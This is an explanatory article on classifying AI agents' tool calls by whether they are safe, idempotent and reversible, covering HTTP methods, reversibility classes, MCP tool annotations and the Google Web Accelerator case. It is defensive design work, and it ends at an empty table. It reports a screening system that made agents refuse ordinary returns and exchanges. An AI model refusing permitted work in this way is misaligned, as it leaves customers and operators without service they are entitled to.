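# Safe, idempotent and reversible operations as limits on the side effects of AI agents

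## What safe, idempotent and reversible mean

In a computer system, a safe operation only reads data. An idempotent operation has the same intended effect whether it runs once or five times. A reversible operation is one after which someone with the right data and permissions can restore the earlier state. The terms "safe" and "idempotent", in this sense, come from web standards, which use them to specify which requests browsers and crawlers may send automatically and which they may repeat. Engineers now apply both terms to AI agents, and add reversibility, because agents change files, databases and payment records without anyone watching each step.

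An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and making a series of tool calls. In a tool call, the agent asks outside software to do something, such as read a file or charge a card. The host application (called a "harness" in some papers) is the program that runs the model, forwards its tool calls and returns the results. A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not require or the user did not want.

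An online shop might use an agent for customer service and some maintenance. The agent can look up orders, search the web, edit the site's files, charge cards, send email and manage the shop's database. It might read a complaint about a broken lamp, find the order, enter a replacement and email the customer. It might also charge a card twice because the first attempt seemed to fail, or empty a database table that it mistook for test data. Whether those errors matter, and for how long, depends a lot on the operations involved.

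### Safe and idempotent requests

HTTP is the protocol through which browsers and most web services exchange requests. Every request names a method, such as GET or DELETE, which states in general terms what the caller wants. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), issued as RFC 9110 (RFC Editor, 2022), calls a method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, meaning that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as a single one. Every safe method is therefore also idempotent, because repeating a request for no change still requests no change. Some idempotent methods are not safe, as IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) shows. The registry gives these properties for six familiar methods; the examples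 come from the shop.

| Method | What the caller asks for | Example | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current state of a resource | Fetch an order | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | The same as GET, without the content | Check whether an order page has changed | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replace the resource's state with the one enclosed | Overwrite a product's record, price included | No | Yes |
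| DELETE | Remove the resource from its address | Take down a product page | No | Yes |
| POST | Process the enclosed data by the resource's own rules | Charge a card | No | No |
| PATCH | Apply a set of changes to the resource | Correct one line of a product's record | No | No |

A "no" in this table means that the method does not guarantee the property, though an individual request may still be harmless. For example, many services accept search queries by POST when they are too long for a web address, and an outside observer cannot tell that these requests only read data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) addresses this by defining a new method, QUERY, that carries content as POST does but is safe and idempotent by definition.

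PATCH is similarly flexible. *PATCH Method for HTTP* (Dusseault and Snell, 2010) defines it as neither safe nor idempotent, but adds that a caller can issue a particular PATCH request in an idempotent way. A request to raise a price by 10% compounds if it arrives twice, whereas a request to set the price to $22 leaves it at $22. The caller can also specify that a change should apply only if the record still has the version tag the caller last saw. A second copy of the 10% rise then fails, because the first copy has changed the tag.

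The definitions of safe and idempotent cover only the effects that the caller requests. According to Fielding, a read remains safe even if the server logs it and the log fills the disk and crashes the server. Following an advertisement's link is also safe, although it often charges the advertiser. Likewise, PUT is still idempotent if the server logs each of five identical requests or keeps an old version for each one. The caller did not request these extra effects and so is not accountable for them.

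Whoever writes the server is therefore responsible for keeping that promise. The protocol doesn't stop a programmer from building a page whose address contains "do=delete" and that deletes something each time anyone fetches it. The standard requires the resource's owner to disable such an action under a safe method, and warns that otherwise an automated program that sends a GET to every address it finds could trigger it. The shop's agent faces much the same problem. If its order lookup also marks the order as handled, and the warehouse drops handled orders from its queue, the agent cannot learn this from the word "lookup". The same weakness affects tool annotations, which are labels that tool authors can attach in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

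"Safe" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A web search containing a customer's home address counts as safe because it isn't a request to change anything, but it still sends the address outside the shop.

Papers on agents do not always follow the web's terminology. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes and calls the harmless one "idempotent", meaning actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. It states that these actions never need undoing. But its formula for the class is the usual definition of idempotency, that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once, and a deletion also satisfies it. Anyone who applied the paper's conclusion to HTTP's idempotent methods would conclude that DELETE never needs undoing.

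### Restoration and compensation

HTTP does not define reversibility or specify whether a DELETE can be undone. The method removes the association between an address and what it pointed to, and the server may destroy the data or keep it. Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state to another, does define reversibility. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on screening agents' tool calls, recounts that definition, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that preceded it. The definition is simple, but it does not cover who could carry out the sequence or whether anyone kept the information needed to do so.

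Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose the shop's agent means to price a lamp at $40 but enters $4. The old price is in the audit log and the agent has permission to edit prices, so it can quickly correct the mistake. But if three customers have already bought the lamp, correcting the price does not reverse those sales. *L3M* (2026), a design for a host application, has a separate class for such operations called "agent-reversible", in which the host can restore the agent's own state although outsiders may already have seen the effect.

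When an action's effects cannot be exactly undone, an agent may still be able to compensate for them with a further action that offsets the first without erasing it. After a refund, for example, the charge and the refund both stay on the customer's statement, and the customer has been without the money for some days. Agents need compensation because much of what they do takes effect in other people's systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, points out that an agent does not own the payments and messages it has sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compensation can itself fail, as a refund would if the customer had closed the account. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly count an action as compensable only if a known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost, which the existence of a refund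 button does not establish by itself.

Restoring and compensating can be hard to tell apart. In one of their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi used an existing tool to create a table in SQLite, a small database engine, and then drop it. With a plain table, the database's structure and rows returned to what they had been. With a table that numbers its own rows, SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, and this remained, empty, after the drop, though few owners would mind. In a more troubling run, a row went into the new table before the drop, as might happen if a colleague had started using it. The database returned exactly to its starting state, and the row was lost. A perfect restoration can therefore destroy work, and a check that only compares the result with the starting state will miss the loss.

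Sources disagree on how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation the same way. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. How much a correction helps depends on what was wrong with the email. A wrong delivery date does little harm once the customer has the right one, but an email that contains another customer's address does harm when it is read, and a second email can't undo that. The correction doesn't restore the original state in either case, so a delivered email is not reversible in the strict sense.

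### How the properties come apart

Every safe operation is also idempotent, but otherwise one property does not reliably predict another. Four operations from the shop, none of them safe, show every combination of idempotent and reversible.

| Operation | Idempotent | Reversible | If it runs twice | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a lamp's price to $22, keeping the old price | Yes | Yes | The price is still $22 | Writing the old price back, if nobody has bought at the new one |
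| Delete the only copy of the database | Yes | No | The database is still gone | Nothing suffices |
| Add a row to the orders table | No | Yes | The table has two new rows | Deleting the row, if nobody has acted on it |
| Send a customer an email | No | No | The customer has two emails | Nothing suffices; a correction may compensate |

The price can be restored only because someone kept the old one, and the same is true of overwriting in general. Let f(s) be the state that results when operation f acts on state s. Then f is idempotent if f(f(s)) = f(s) for every s. It is reversible from the result alone if some operation g can always recover the old state from the new state alone, so that g(f(s)) = s for every s. Now suppose f is both. Applying g to each side of f(f(s)) = f(s) gives f(s) = s, so f never changes anything.

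An idempotent operation that changes something must therefore lose information, so undoing it requires a copy of the old state from somewhere else. If a price is changed from $20 to $22, the old price can't be worked out from the new one. Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of an exact inverse, but if the flag was already set, unsetting it does not restore the earlier state. HTTP allows a server to keep a revision history behind an idempotent PUT, which can supply the missing copy. The shop's agent can retry PUT and DELETE with the least risk, but somebody has to save the old state first if those changes are to be reversible.

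Idempotency limits only the harm from repeating an operation. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, even if doing it once is harmful. Deleting the database is idempotent, but if the agent should not have deleted it, the first call does all the damage.

Even that limit holds only if nothing happens between the copies of the request. If the agent sets the price to $22, the shop's manager raises it to $25, and a delayed duplicate of the agent's request then arrives, the price drops back to $22. A version condition like the one Dusseault and Snell recommend for PATCH would stop the duplicate.

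### What each property permits

An agent can explore without supervision if it uses only safe operations. HTTP separates safe methods from the rest so that crawlers, and browsers that load pages in advance, can run without causing harm, and so that a program can put tighter limits on unsafe requests while it handles untrusted content. The shop can let its agent search a thousand orders overnight for late ones, provided that the lookups really are read-only.

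Idempotency permits retries. When a connection drops before the response arrives, the caller cannot determine whether the request took effect. It can resend a PUT or DELETE, though the second response may differ from the first. Under Fielding's rule, it should not automatically retry a POST unless it can determine that the particular request is idempotent or that the original never took effect. That rule applies to card charges, so a payment service may accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it carry out a charge at most once however often the request arrives.

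Reversibility makes it possible to correct course even when the agent has made no mistake. Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their procedure finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse, returns to the point just before it, compensates where it can and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps such as planning an event, the procedure discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than starting over, with results about as good. The simulated tools had labels showing how far each action could be reversed, and the shop can't count on having those.

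By definition, no planner can fully satisfy the new request once the agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with it. For example, if the agent has emailed a discount code to everyone and the shop's owner then decides that the discount was only for returning customers, the agent can't take the code back.

Support for correction is rare in research on long-running agents. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

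## Classifying what an agent can do

Limiting an agent's side effects has to start with listing the tools it can call and judging how much of each tool's effect somebody could undo. The list must cover everything a tool can do, because the agent may use it in ways nobody planned. If the shop's database tool accepts any command in SQL, the language programs use to query and change most databases, the agent can delete the stock table with it, even if the owner thinks of the tool as a way to check stock.

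The shop's list should record idempotency and reversibility separately, since neither predicts the other. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) adds another property, which is whether two calls give the same result in either order. Two additions to a counter give the same total in either order, but deleting a record before someone else re-creates it has a different result from deleting it afterwards. Most schemes that researchers have proposed for agents deal with reversibility.

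### Five classes of reversibility

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme that sorts calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that change nothing to R4 for calls that nobody can undo.

| Class | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | Whoever is acting can restore the earlier state exactly |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost |
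| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access rights, passwords, availability or physical things also belong here |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another consequence that nobody can recall or offset |

A call qualifies for R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: a record, the authority to use it and no outside observer. An audit log supplies only the record. If the shop's hosting company keeps nightly backups that only its staff can restore, a deletion belongs in R3, even though the data still exist.

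The class describes a call that works as requested, so the scheme does not cover a bug that makes a tool delete the wrong file. When a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. A tool that updates an order and sends the customer a message from the agent is therefore R4. But if the update merely triggers an automatic notice, the update alone determines the class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notice will assign higher classes. The shop would do well to count them, since an automatic notice with the wrong price misleads a customer as much as one the agent wrote.

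Any call that the scheme doesn't cover gets R4. This will often be too strict, but interrupting somebody to approve a harmless call is much less serious than letting a destructive call run unreviewed in R0.

A designer can lower a call's class by changing the circumstances. If the shop saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, and records how to restore the copy and how long it will keep it, the edits can count as R1 instead of R4. The host application must confirm that the copy exists before the agent makes the edit. If the copying fails, the edit is R4 again. A copy of a private file can't justify a lower class for a payment, and nothing lowers the class of a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks only that the shop has declared and confirmed the copy. It doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete.

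### Why one tool can need several classes

The shop's SQL tool can count orders or delete them, depending on the command the agent passes. Waghmare and Sufi give such a tool a base class, which reflects the broadest effect the tool can have, and an ordered list of rules that assign other classes to particular arguments. The first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base class applies.

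A rule that lowers a command's risk class should match only a narrow form that the designer knows is harmless. A command with no obviously dangerous word can still do damage, even if it begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data, because SELECT can call functions stored in the database. For example, if the database has a function called purge_old_orders, "SELECT purge_old_orders()" looks like a read but may delete a year of records.

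Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rules and got the expected class every time. However, they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

Applied to the shop, the criteria give something like the following inventory.

| Call | Idempotent | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | R0 | It changes nothing, if the lookup really only reads |
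| Search the web for a lamp part | Yes | R0 | It changes nothing; with a customer's data in the query, it is a disclosure and so R4 |
| Replace the text of an unpublished page, old text saved | Yes | R1 | The agent can write the old text back, and no outsider has seen the new text |
| Replace the text of an unpublished page, no copy saved | Yes | R4 | The old text is gone |
| Charge a card | No | R2 | The shop can refund the charge for a known fee; if a refund needs the bank's help, R3 |
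| Remove a colleague's access to the database | Yes | R3 | Changes to access belong in R3 |
| Send a customer an email | No | R4 | The customer may read it at once |
| Run an SQL command of an approved, read-only form | Yes | R0 | It changes nothing |
| Run any other SQL command | Not guaranteed | R4 | It could delete the only copy of the data |

The two page edits call the same tool with the same arguments, but they are at opposite ends of the scale of changes because the shop kept a copy in only one case. An inventory therefore describes a particular business as well as its tools. The shop can't simply reuse another company's inventory, and it has to revise its own whenever it changes a tool, a backup schedule or a refund agreement.

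### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to host applications. The registry labels each tool with a draft base class.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Labels upheld on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
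| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

If these labels are roughly right, most tools only read, and more than half of the rest can do something irreversible. The counts don't show how often agents take irreversible actions, because a tool's base class reflects its worst use, and many R4 tools also have harmless uses.

The last column comes from a review by Sufi, one of the two coauthors. He considered 150 tools but declined to rate two, both from the payment company Stripe, because he lacked evidence about how they worked. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower. An AI system had helped draft the registry. An AI system also proposed most of the ratings, and Sufi approved 139 of them in batches. He was the only reviewer, although the original plan called for three. The review is therefore weak evidence that any particular label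 is correct.

The comparison is better evidence of which tools are hard to classify. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, and most of the disagreement was about these. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match from 51% to about 74%. The reviewer's labels mostly matched the registry's for tools that only read and for irreversible ones, but differed for those in between. Sufi moved 15 of the 31 R1 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. The differences depended partly on whether outsiders would have seen the change and on who could carry out the recovery.

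A mistaken label loosens control over changes most in R1, because Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy lets an agent make R1 changes on its own and report them afterwards. A designer who has time to check only some labels should start with R1.

Labels for read operations also need checking. The AI system proposed R0 for a browser tool called browser_find, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file.

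### Searching for an undo before each call

*POLAR* describes a system that looks for a way to undo each proposed change before the agent makes it, rather than relying on a fixed label that marks a tool's effects as reversible. A human curator first writes down how each tool that changes something relates to the tools that might reverse it. Before a call, the system rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of executed calls, so it doesn't depend on the model's memory. It then works backwards through the proposed changes, looking for a step that would undo each one.

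Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in that entry. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a deadline, scores w if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is the value the curator has set for what the step doesn't undo, such as a cancellation fee. A change that uses something up permanently, or takes effect outside the system, scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if any change has no undo step.

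Suppose the shop's curator is 90% confident that a refund compensates for a card charge, and sets the loss at 0.1. The charge scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the system allows it. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72, and the system refuses it. If the sequence also includes an email, the score is 0 whatever the other steps contribute. The confidence and loss figures are one person's judgement. The tested version also didn't carry out the undo steps or simulate the state after the call, so the recoveries it found were plausible but unproven.

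The researchers tested the system with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They ran each model 150 times in each domain, with and without the system, and compared the average scores for completing tasks. The average rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower with the system than without it.

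Five of the six models did worse in retail, which is closer to the shop's business; gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The system most often refused requests to return or exchange delivered goods, because the curator had classed them as effects outside the system. With that model alone, it refused 150 returns and 103 exchanges. Customers often ask for returns, and an agent that won't accept them is much less useful to a shop, so a low score is a good reason to take more care over a call but often doesn't justify refusing it.

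The search may have contributed little even to the airline gains. In a further test, the researchers let the system count only exact inverses. The curator had found none for the airline's tools, so this version refused nearly every change. Scores with the model Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in a comparable run. Weaker models may have made fewer mistakes because they made fewer changes. The experiment also did not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

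### Comparing the schemes

The four classes that Zhai and colleagues use in *Revisable by Design* line up with the other two schemes as follows.

| Effect of the call | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | *POLAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | R0 | Idempotent | No score; the system checks only changes |
| Has an exact inverse | R1 | Reversible | w |
| Has an approximate remedy | R2 | Compensable | w × (1 − loss) |
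| Needs another person to recover | R3 | No separate class | No separate score |
| Has no remedy | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

Anyone who combines labels from these sources needs to rename the class that Zhai and colleagues call "idempotent", so that deletions aren't grouped with reads. Their scheme also has no separate class for recoveries that need someone else's help. That suits their purpose of working out what an agent can still revise, but the distinction matters to the shop when the only person who can restore its database is asleep.

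Zhai and colleagues use their classes to describe whole tasks as well as single actions. Their reversibility ratio is the share of a task's available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. If six of a task's eight tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75. They conclude that, in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ratio) × n can be expected to cause a loss that no planner can avoid if the user's wishes change.

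That conclusion doesn't follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent whose only two tools look up orders and send email has a ratio of 0.5. If it makes 200 lookups and then sends one email, only one of its 201 actions can't be undone, rather than half. The ratio is a fair warning about what an agent could do, but the shop would have to count calls to predict its actual behavior well.

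Their practical advice doesn't depend on the ratio. Since a better model cannot recall a delivered email, they recommend changing the tools by adding ways to compensate, making actions reversible by default, and putting irreversible steps as late as possible.

### Why the HTTP method is little help

HTTP separates reads such as GET from writes such as POST and DELETE, but the shop can't use this distinction to decide which of the agent's MCP tool calls to check. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the part of the specification that covers web connections, requires the host application to send every message as a new POST request to a single address. Its examples of tool calls, a weather lookup for Seattle and an SQL command that reads a table of users, are both sent by POST, as a command to delete the table would be.

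Until July 2026, MCP servers could also offer a GET address, which carried messages from the server to the host application. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that this was replaced by a stream that the host application opens with a POST. The new HTTP method QUERY, which marks a request as safe even though it carries content, can't help either while MCP requires POST. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for web services, pose the same problem when they accept both reads and changes by POST. However, a GraphQL request that changes data should contain the keyword "mutation", so a program can tell the two apart by reading the request's content.

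Since the July revision, each MCP request must repeat certain details in its headers, the lines that come before the content. A gateway, a program that inspects traffic on its way to the server, can easily find them there. The post announcing the revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a search for otters, in which one header contains the MCP method, "tools/call", and another contains the tool's name, "search". The method is no more informative than POST, since "tools/call" covers both a weather lookup and a card charge. But the name lets a gateway allow or block particular tools without opening the message, and a server must reject a request whose headers don't match its content.

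A tool's name is still not enough to classify a call when the class depends on the arguments. A tool's author can also choose arguments to copy into headers, but the specification's SQL example copies only the region where the database runs. The SQL command stays in the request body, so a gateway that reads only headers can't distinguish a command that counts a shop's orders from one that deletes them.

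### Tool annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) restores the distinction between reads and writes, but in the tool's description. Since March 2025, a tool's author has been able to attach four true-or-false labels, called hints. *Class ToolAnnotations*, an MCP reference page for programmers, defines them.

| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Value to assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads and doesn't change state | False |
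| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive changes; "false" means that it only adds things | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints are relevant mainly to tools that aren't read-only. All four hints default to the worst case, so a host application should treat an unlabelled tool as one that writes, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with external systems. Waghmare and Sufi treat calls they don't recognise in much the same way. Host applications vary in how strictly they apply these defaults, according to a post reviewing the first year of annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

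"Destructive" here means changing or removing existing data, whether or not the change can be undone. Replacing the text of a product page is destructive, though the shop can restore the old text from a saved copy. An email only adds a message to somebody's inbox, so the developer of an email tool could fairly set destructiveHint to false, though nobody can take the email back. A host application that relied only on this hint would treat the page edit as riskier than the email.

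The defaults protect the shop when labels are missing, but not when they are false. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires host applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and the programmers' reference forbids basing any decision about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

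During the original review of MCP's tool labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore labels from untrusted servers. The group compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol observes that most applications now treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. Because that is a low bar, the shop should classify a downloaded server's tools itself, but it can reasonably rely on hints that its own staff wrote and checked.

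### How often tool authors use the hints

Trofimov and Novikov counted annotations on 98,291 tools in July 2026. They requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers that had a remote address in the official MCP registry, a public directory, and a little over half returned at least one tool. They did not call any of the tools, so they measured what tool authors declare, not what the tools do.

Of all the tools, 74% carry at least one hint. But a single publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls to about 53%.

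| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Destructive hint set, on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The destructive hint seems the most useful one for preventing accidents. Tool authors set it on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools they had also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools carry a destructive hint that applies, whether true or false. Many of the other 87% only read, so they don't need one. The 3.1% figure is ambiguous because destructive tools may be rare, or their authors may omit the hint and rely on the default.

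The census covered tools on remote servers. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) looked at servers that users install and run on their own machines. He drew 400 at random from those published through npm, a large distributor of JavaScript software, and tried to start each once, without fixing any or supplying passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

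In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the share without annotations was 41.5%, so judging by popular servers gives too favourable an impression. The random sample also split cleanly by server, with 72 servers annotating every tool and 122 annotating none. Missing hints therefore seem to reflect an author's decision about a whole server more than oversights on individual tools.

The two studies sampled different kinds of server, and neither tested whether the hints were true. Together they suggest that roughly half of available tools have no hints, excluding those from the one very large publisher. For those tools, a host application can rely only on the defaults, so it can't tell a lookup from a deletion.

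### What the hints cannot express

Where hints exist, they often lead to a different class from the one a person would choose. Waghmare and Sufi translated hints into their own classes by a fixed rule. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches the outside world became R4. Among the remaining tools, those that only add things became R1 and destructive ones became R3. They could make this comparison for 481 of the 536 tools in their registry. The two classes differed for 118 of the 481, or about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class for 85 and the lower class for 33.

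If the shop required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would add an approval step for 41 tools and remove it for 20 others. Ten of those 20 had read-only hints but were labelled irreversible in the registry. This doesn't prove the hints wrong, because the registry's labels are drafts and its own reviewer overturned many of them. But a designer with both sources could usefully start by checking those ten tools.

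Part of the mismatch was unavoidable, because no combination of hints means "compensable". The rule could therefore never produce R2, and it classified all 13 R2 tools in the comparison differently. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the hints also provide no way to state which call reverses a change, who has the authority to make that call, what it would cost, or how long it remains possible. Those facts largely determine whether the shop can recover from a mistake.

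Trofimov and Novikov reached a similar conclusion by starting from failures. They listed eight ways a series of tool calls can leave the world in the wrong state and asked what a host application would need to know or control to prevent each one. The hints help with only one of the eight, duplicated effects, and only partly. A tool's author can use idempotentHint to declare that repeating a call does no further harm, but the hints include no idempotency key to make a card charge safe to repeat.

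The hints don't adequately cover the other seven. If the connection fails during a charge, the host application can't learn from them how to check whether the charge went through. They also can't indicate that a tool can hold a payment before completing it, who will see the result of a call, or that two calls conflict, as when two agents rewrite the same product page from the same old version. An author can put such information in a tool's written description or input format, but the host application then has to handle each tool as a special case.

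The hints also apply to a whole tool rather than to each call. The developer of the shop's SQL tool has to choose one value of `readOnlyHint` for every command the tool will ever run. Because the tool can also change data, the accurate value is `false`, which makes counting today's orders look as risky as deleting them. To let reads pass freely, the developer has to offer a second tool that can only read.

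An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering six proposals to change the annotations, and whether hints should be able to vary while a tool is running. The July 2026 revision lists no changes to the four hints.

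## Keeping read access harmless

The simplest way to limit an agent's side effects is to give it read-only access. But some requests that look like reads change state, and a request that changes nothing can still expose a customer's data.

### Google Web Accelerator

The first problem arose on the web in May 2005, when Google released a test version of Web Accelerator. The program fetched linked pages in advance so that they would open faster if the user clicked. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that users of Basecamp and Backpack, two web applications from the company 37signals, soon complained about deleted accounts. The applications had put deletion behind ordinary links, which browsers fetch with GET, and the accelerator had followed them. Another user couldn't stay signed in to his email because, he believed, the program kept following the "sign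 out" link.

In *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a blog post signed "Jason", 37signals president Jason Fried warned other developers about the accelerator. It requested the address of a "delete" link directly, which bypassed the web page's confirmation box because the box appeared only when someone clicked the link. An agent that calls the shop's server without going through its web pages would also bypass such a box, so the shop has to put any confirmation on the server or in the host application.

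Requiring a login didn't help either. In the comments under Jason Fried's post, David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer at 37signals, explained that many developers had put deletion links behind a login because search engines' crawlers couldn't get past it. But the accelerator ran on the user's own computer and had access to whatever the user saw. The shop's agent has much the same access if it works through a staff member's account.

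Google had tried to guess which links to avoid. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark, since addresses that trigger a deletion usually contain one. A link ending in "/pages/12/delete" has no question mark, so it would pass that filter.

Mayer suggested that some sites weren't complying with the standard, but conceded that Google's assumption about question marks might be wrong. Fried admitted that deletion should use a button, which can send a POST, but thought Google should have allowed for the many sites that broke the rule. When the accelerator returned that October, Bicking (2005) took Fried's side more bluntly in *Google at it again*, arguing that everyone who used the web knew GET wasn't always safe and that Google was pretending otherwise.

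Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, but standards writers define that phrase as permitting exceptions for good reasons. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, first argued that requiring a login justified an exception. He changed his mind the same day, after commenters pointed out that a malicious page can make a logged-in visitor's browser send a dangerous GET request. He then learned that switching to POST doesn't stop that attack.

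The current standard is stricter, since Fielding says page owners "MUST" disable such actions under GET. Client programs should make users aware of an unsafe action before requesting it. This settles who is at fault, but an agent's owner can't rely on old websites to comply. In 2005, 37signals' customers lost data even though Google had the better reading of the standard.

Bicking also raised a case that no rule about methods handles well. Opening an email is a read operation, yet people expect the mail program to mark the message as read. If the shop's agent goes through the support inbox overnight, staff may find every message marked as read and overlook the ones that still need an answer.

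### Unsubscribe links

Mail scanners later caused a similar problem. Many marketing emails carry an unsubscribe address in their headers, and anti-spam software often fetches every address it finds there. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that this could unsubscribe people who had done nothing, and that senders had no mechanical way to tell a scanner's request from a person's. Senders responded by showing a page with a confirmation button, which scanners did not press.

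That page made it hard for mail services to unsubscribe a user themselves, for instance when the user reported a message as junk. Levine and Herkula's standard, RFC 8058, therefore separates the two requests by method. A GET to the unsubscribe address still leads to the ordinary page. A POST to the same address, containing the fixed text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click", removes the subscriber at once, and the mail service must not send it without the user's consent. The email's sender must not redirect the POST, because many browsers have turned redirected POSTs into GETs.

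This remedy works only while scanners do nothing but fetch pages, and some automated clients do more. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers also send POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests. The less common methods make up under 1.5% of the crawlers' requests and come from scripts that run while a page is displayed. An agent that opens pages in a full browser runs their scripts too, so its "open page" tool can send writes that the agent never chose. A tool that only downloads the page's text avoids this but misses anything the scripts would have added.

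### QUERY

Reschke and colleagues published RFC 10008 on June 15, 2026, as a Proposed Standard that defines QUERY, the safe alternative to POST for long searches. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) describes QUERY as the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010.

Reschke and colleagues point out that a caller who puts a search in a GET request's address often can't know the maximum length in advance, because the request may pass through several systems with different limits. Addresses are also more likely than a request's content to be logged, and they may be saved in bookmarks. Developers have sometimes put the search in the GET request's content instead, but HTTP gives that content no general meaning, and some servers reject the request. The QUERY method gives the content a defined role, and a server that doesn't recognise the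 method should return an error.

Suppose the shop's agent has to check 3,000 order numbers against a list of delayed parcels. With QUERY, it can send all the numbers in the request content, and the host application can safely repeat the request if the connection drops. A cache can also reuse the answer, provided it compares the content as well as the address.

QUERY still relies on the server to treat the request as read-only. Reschke and colleagues use SQL as one of their example formats, and a server that ran any SQL it received could delete the orders table in response to a "safe" request. The shop also cannot assume that the services it uses support QUERY. Some programming tools do, but InfoQ expects adoption to take years.

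### Enforcing read-only access

In its security guidance, OpenAI advises businesses that use agents to have access controls that keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. For read access, this means something outside the agent has to block writes, whatever the tool's label or the request's method. The shop can do this in several ways, each with a gap.

| Limit | What refuses the write | How a change can still happen |
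|---|---|---|
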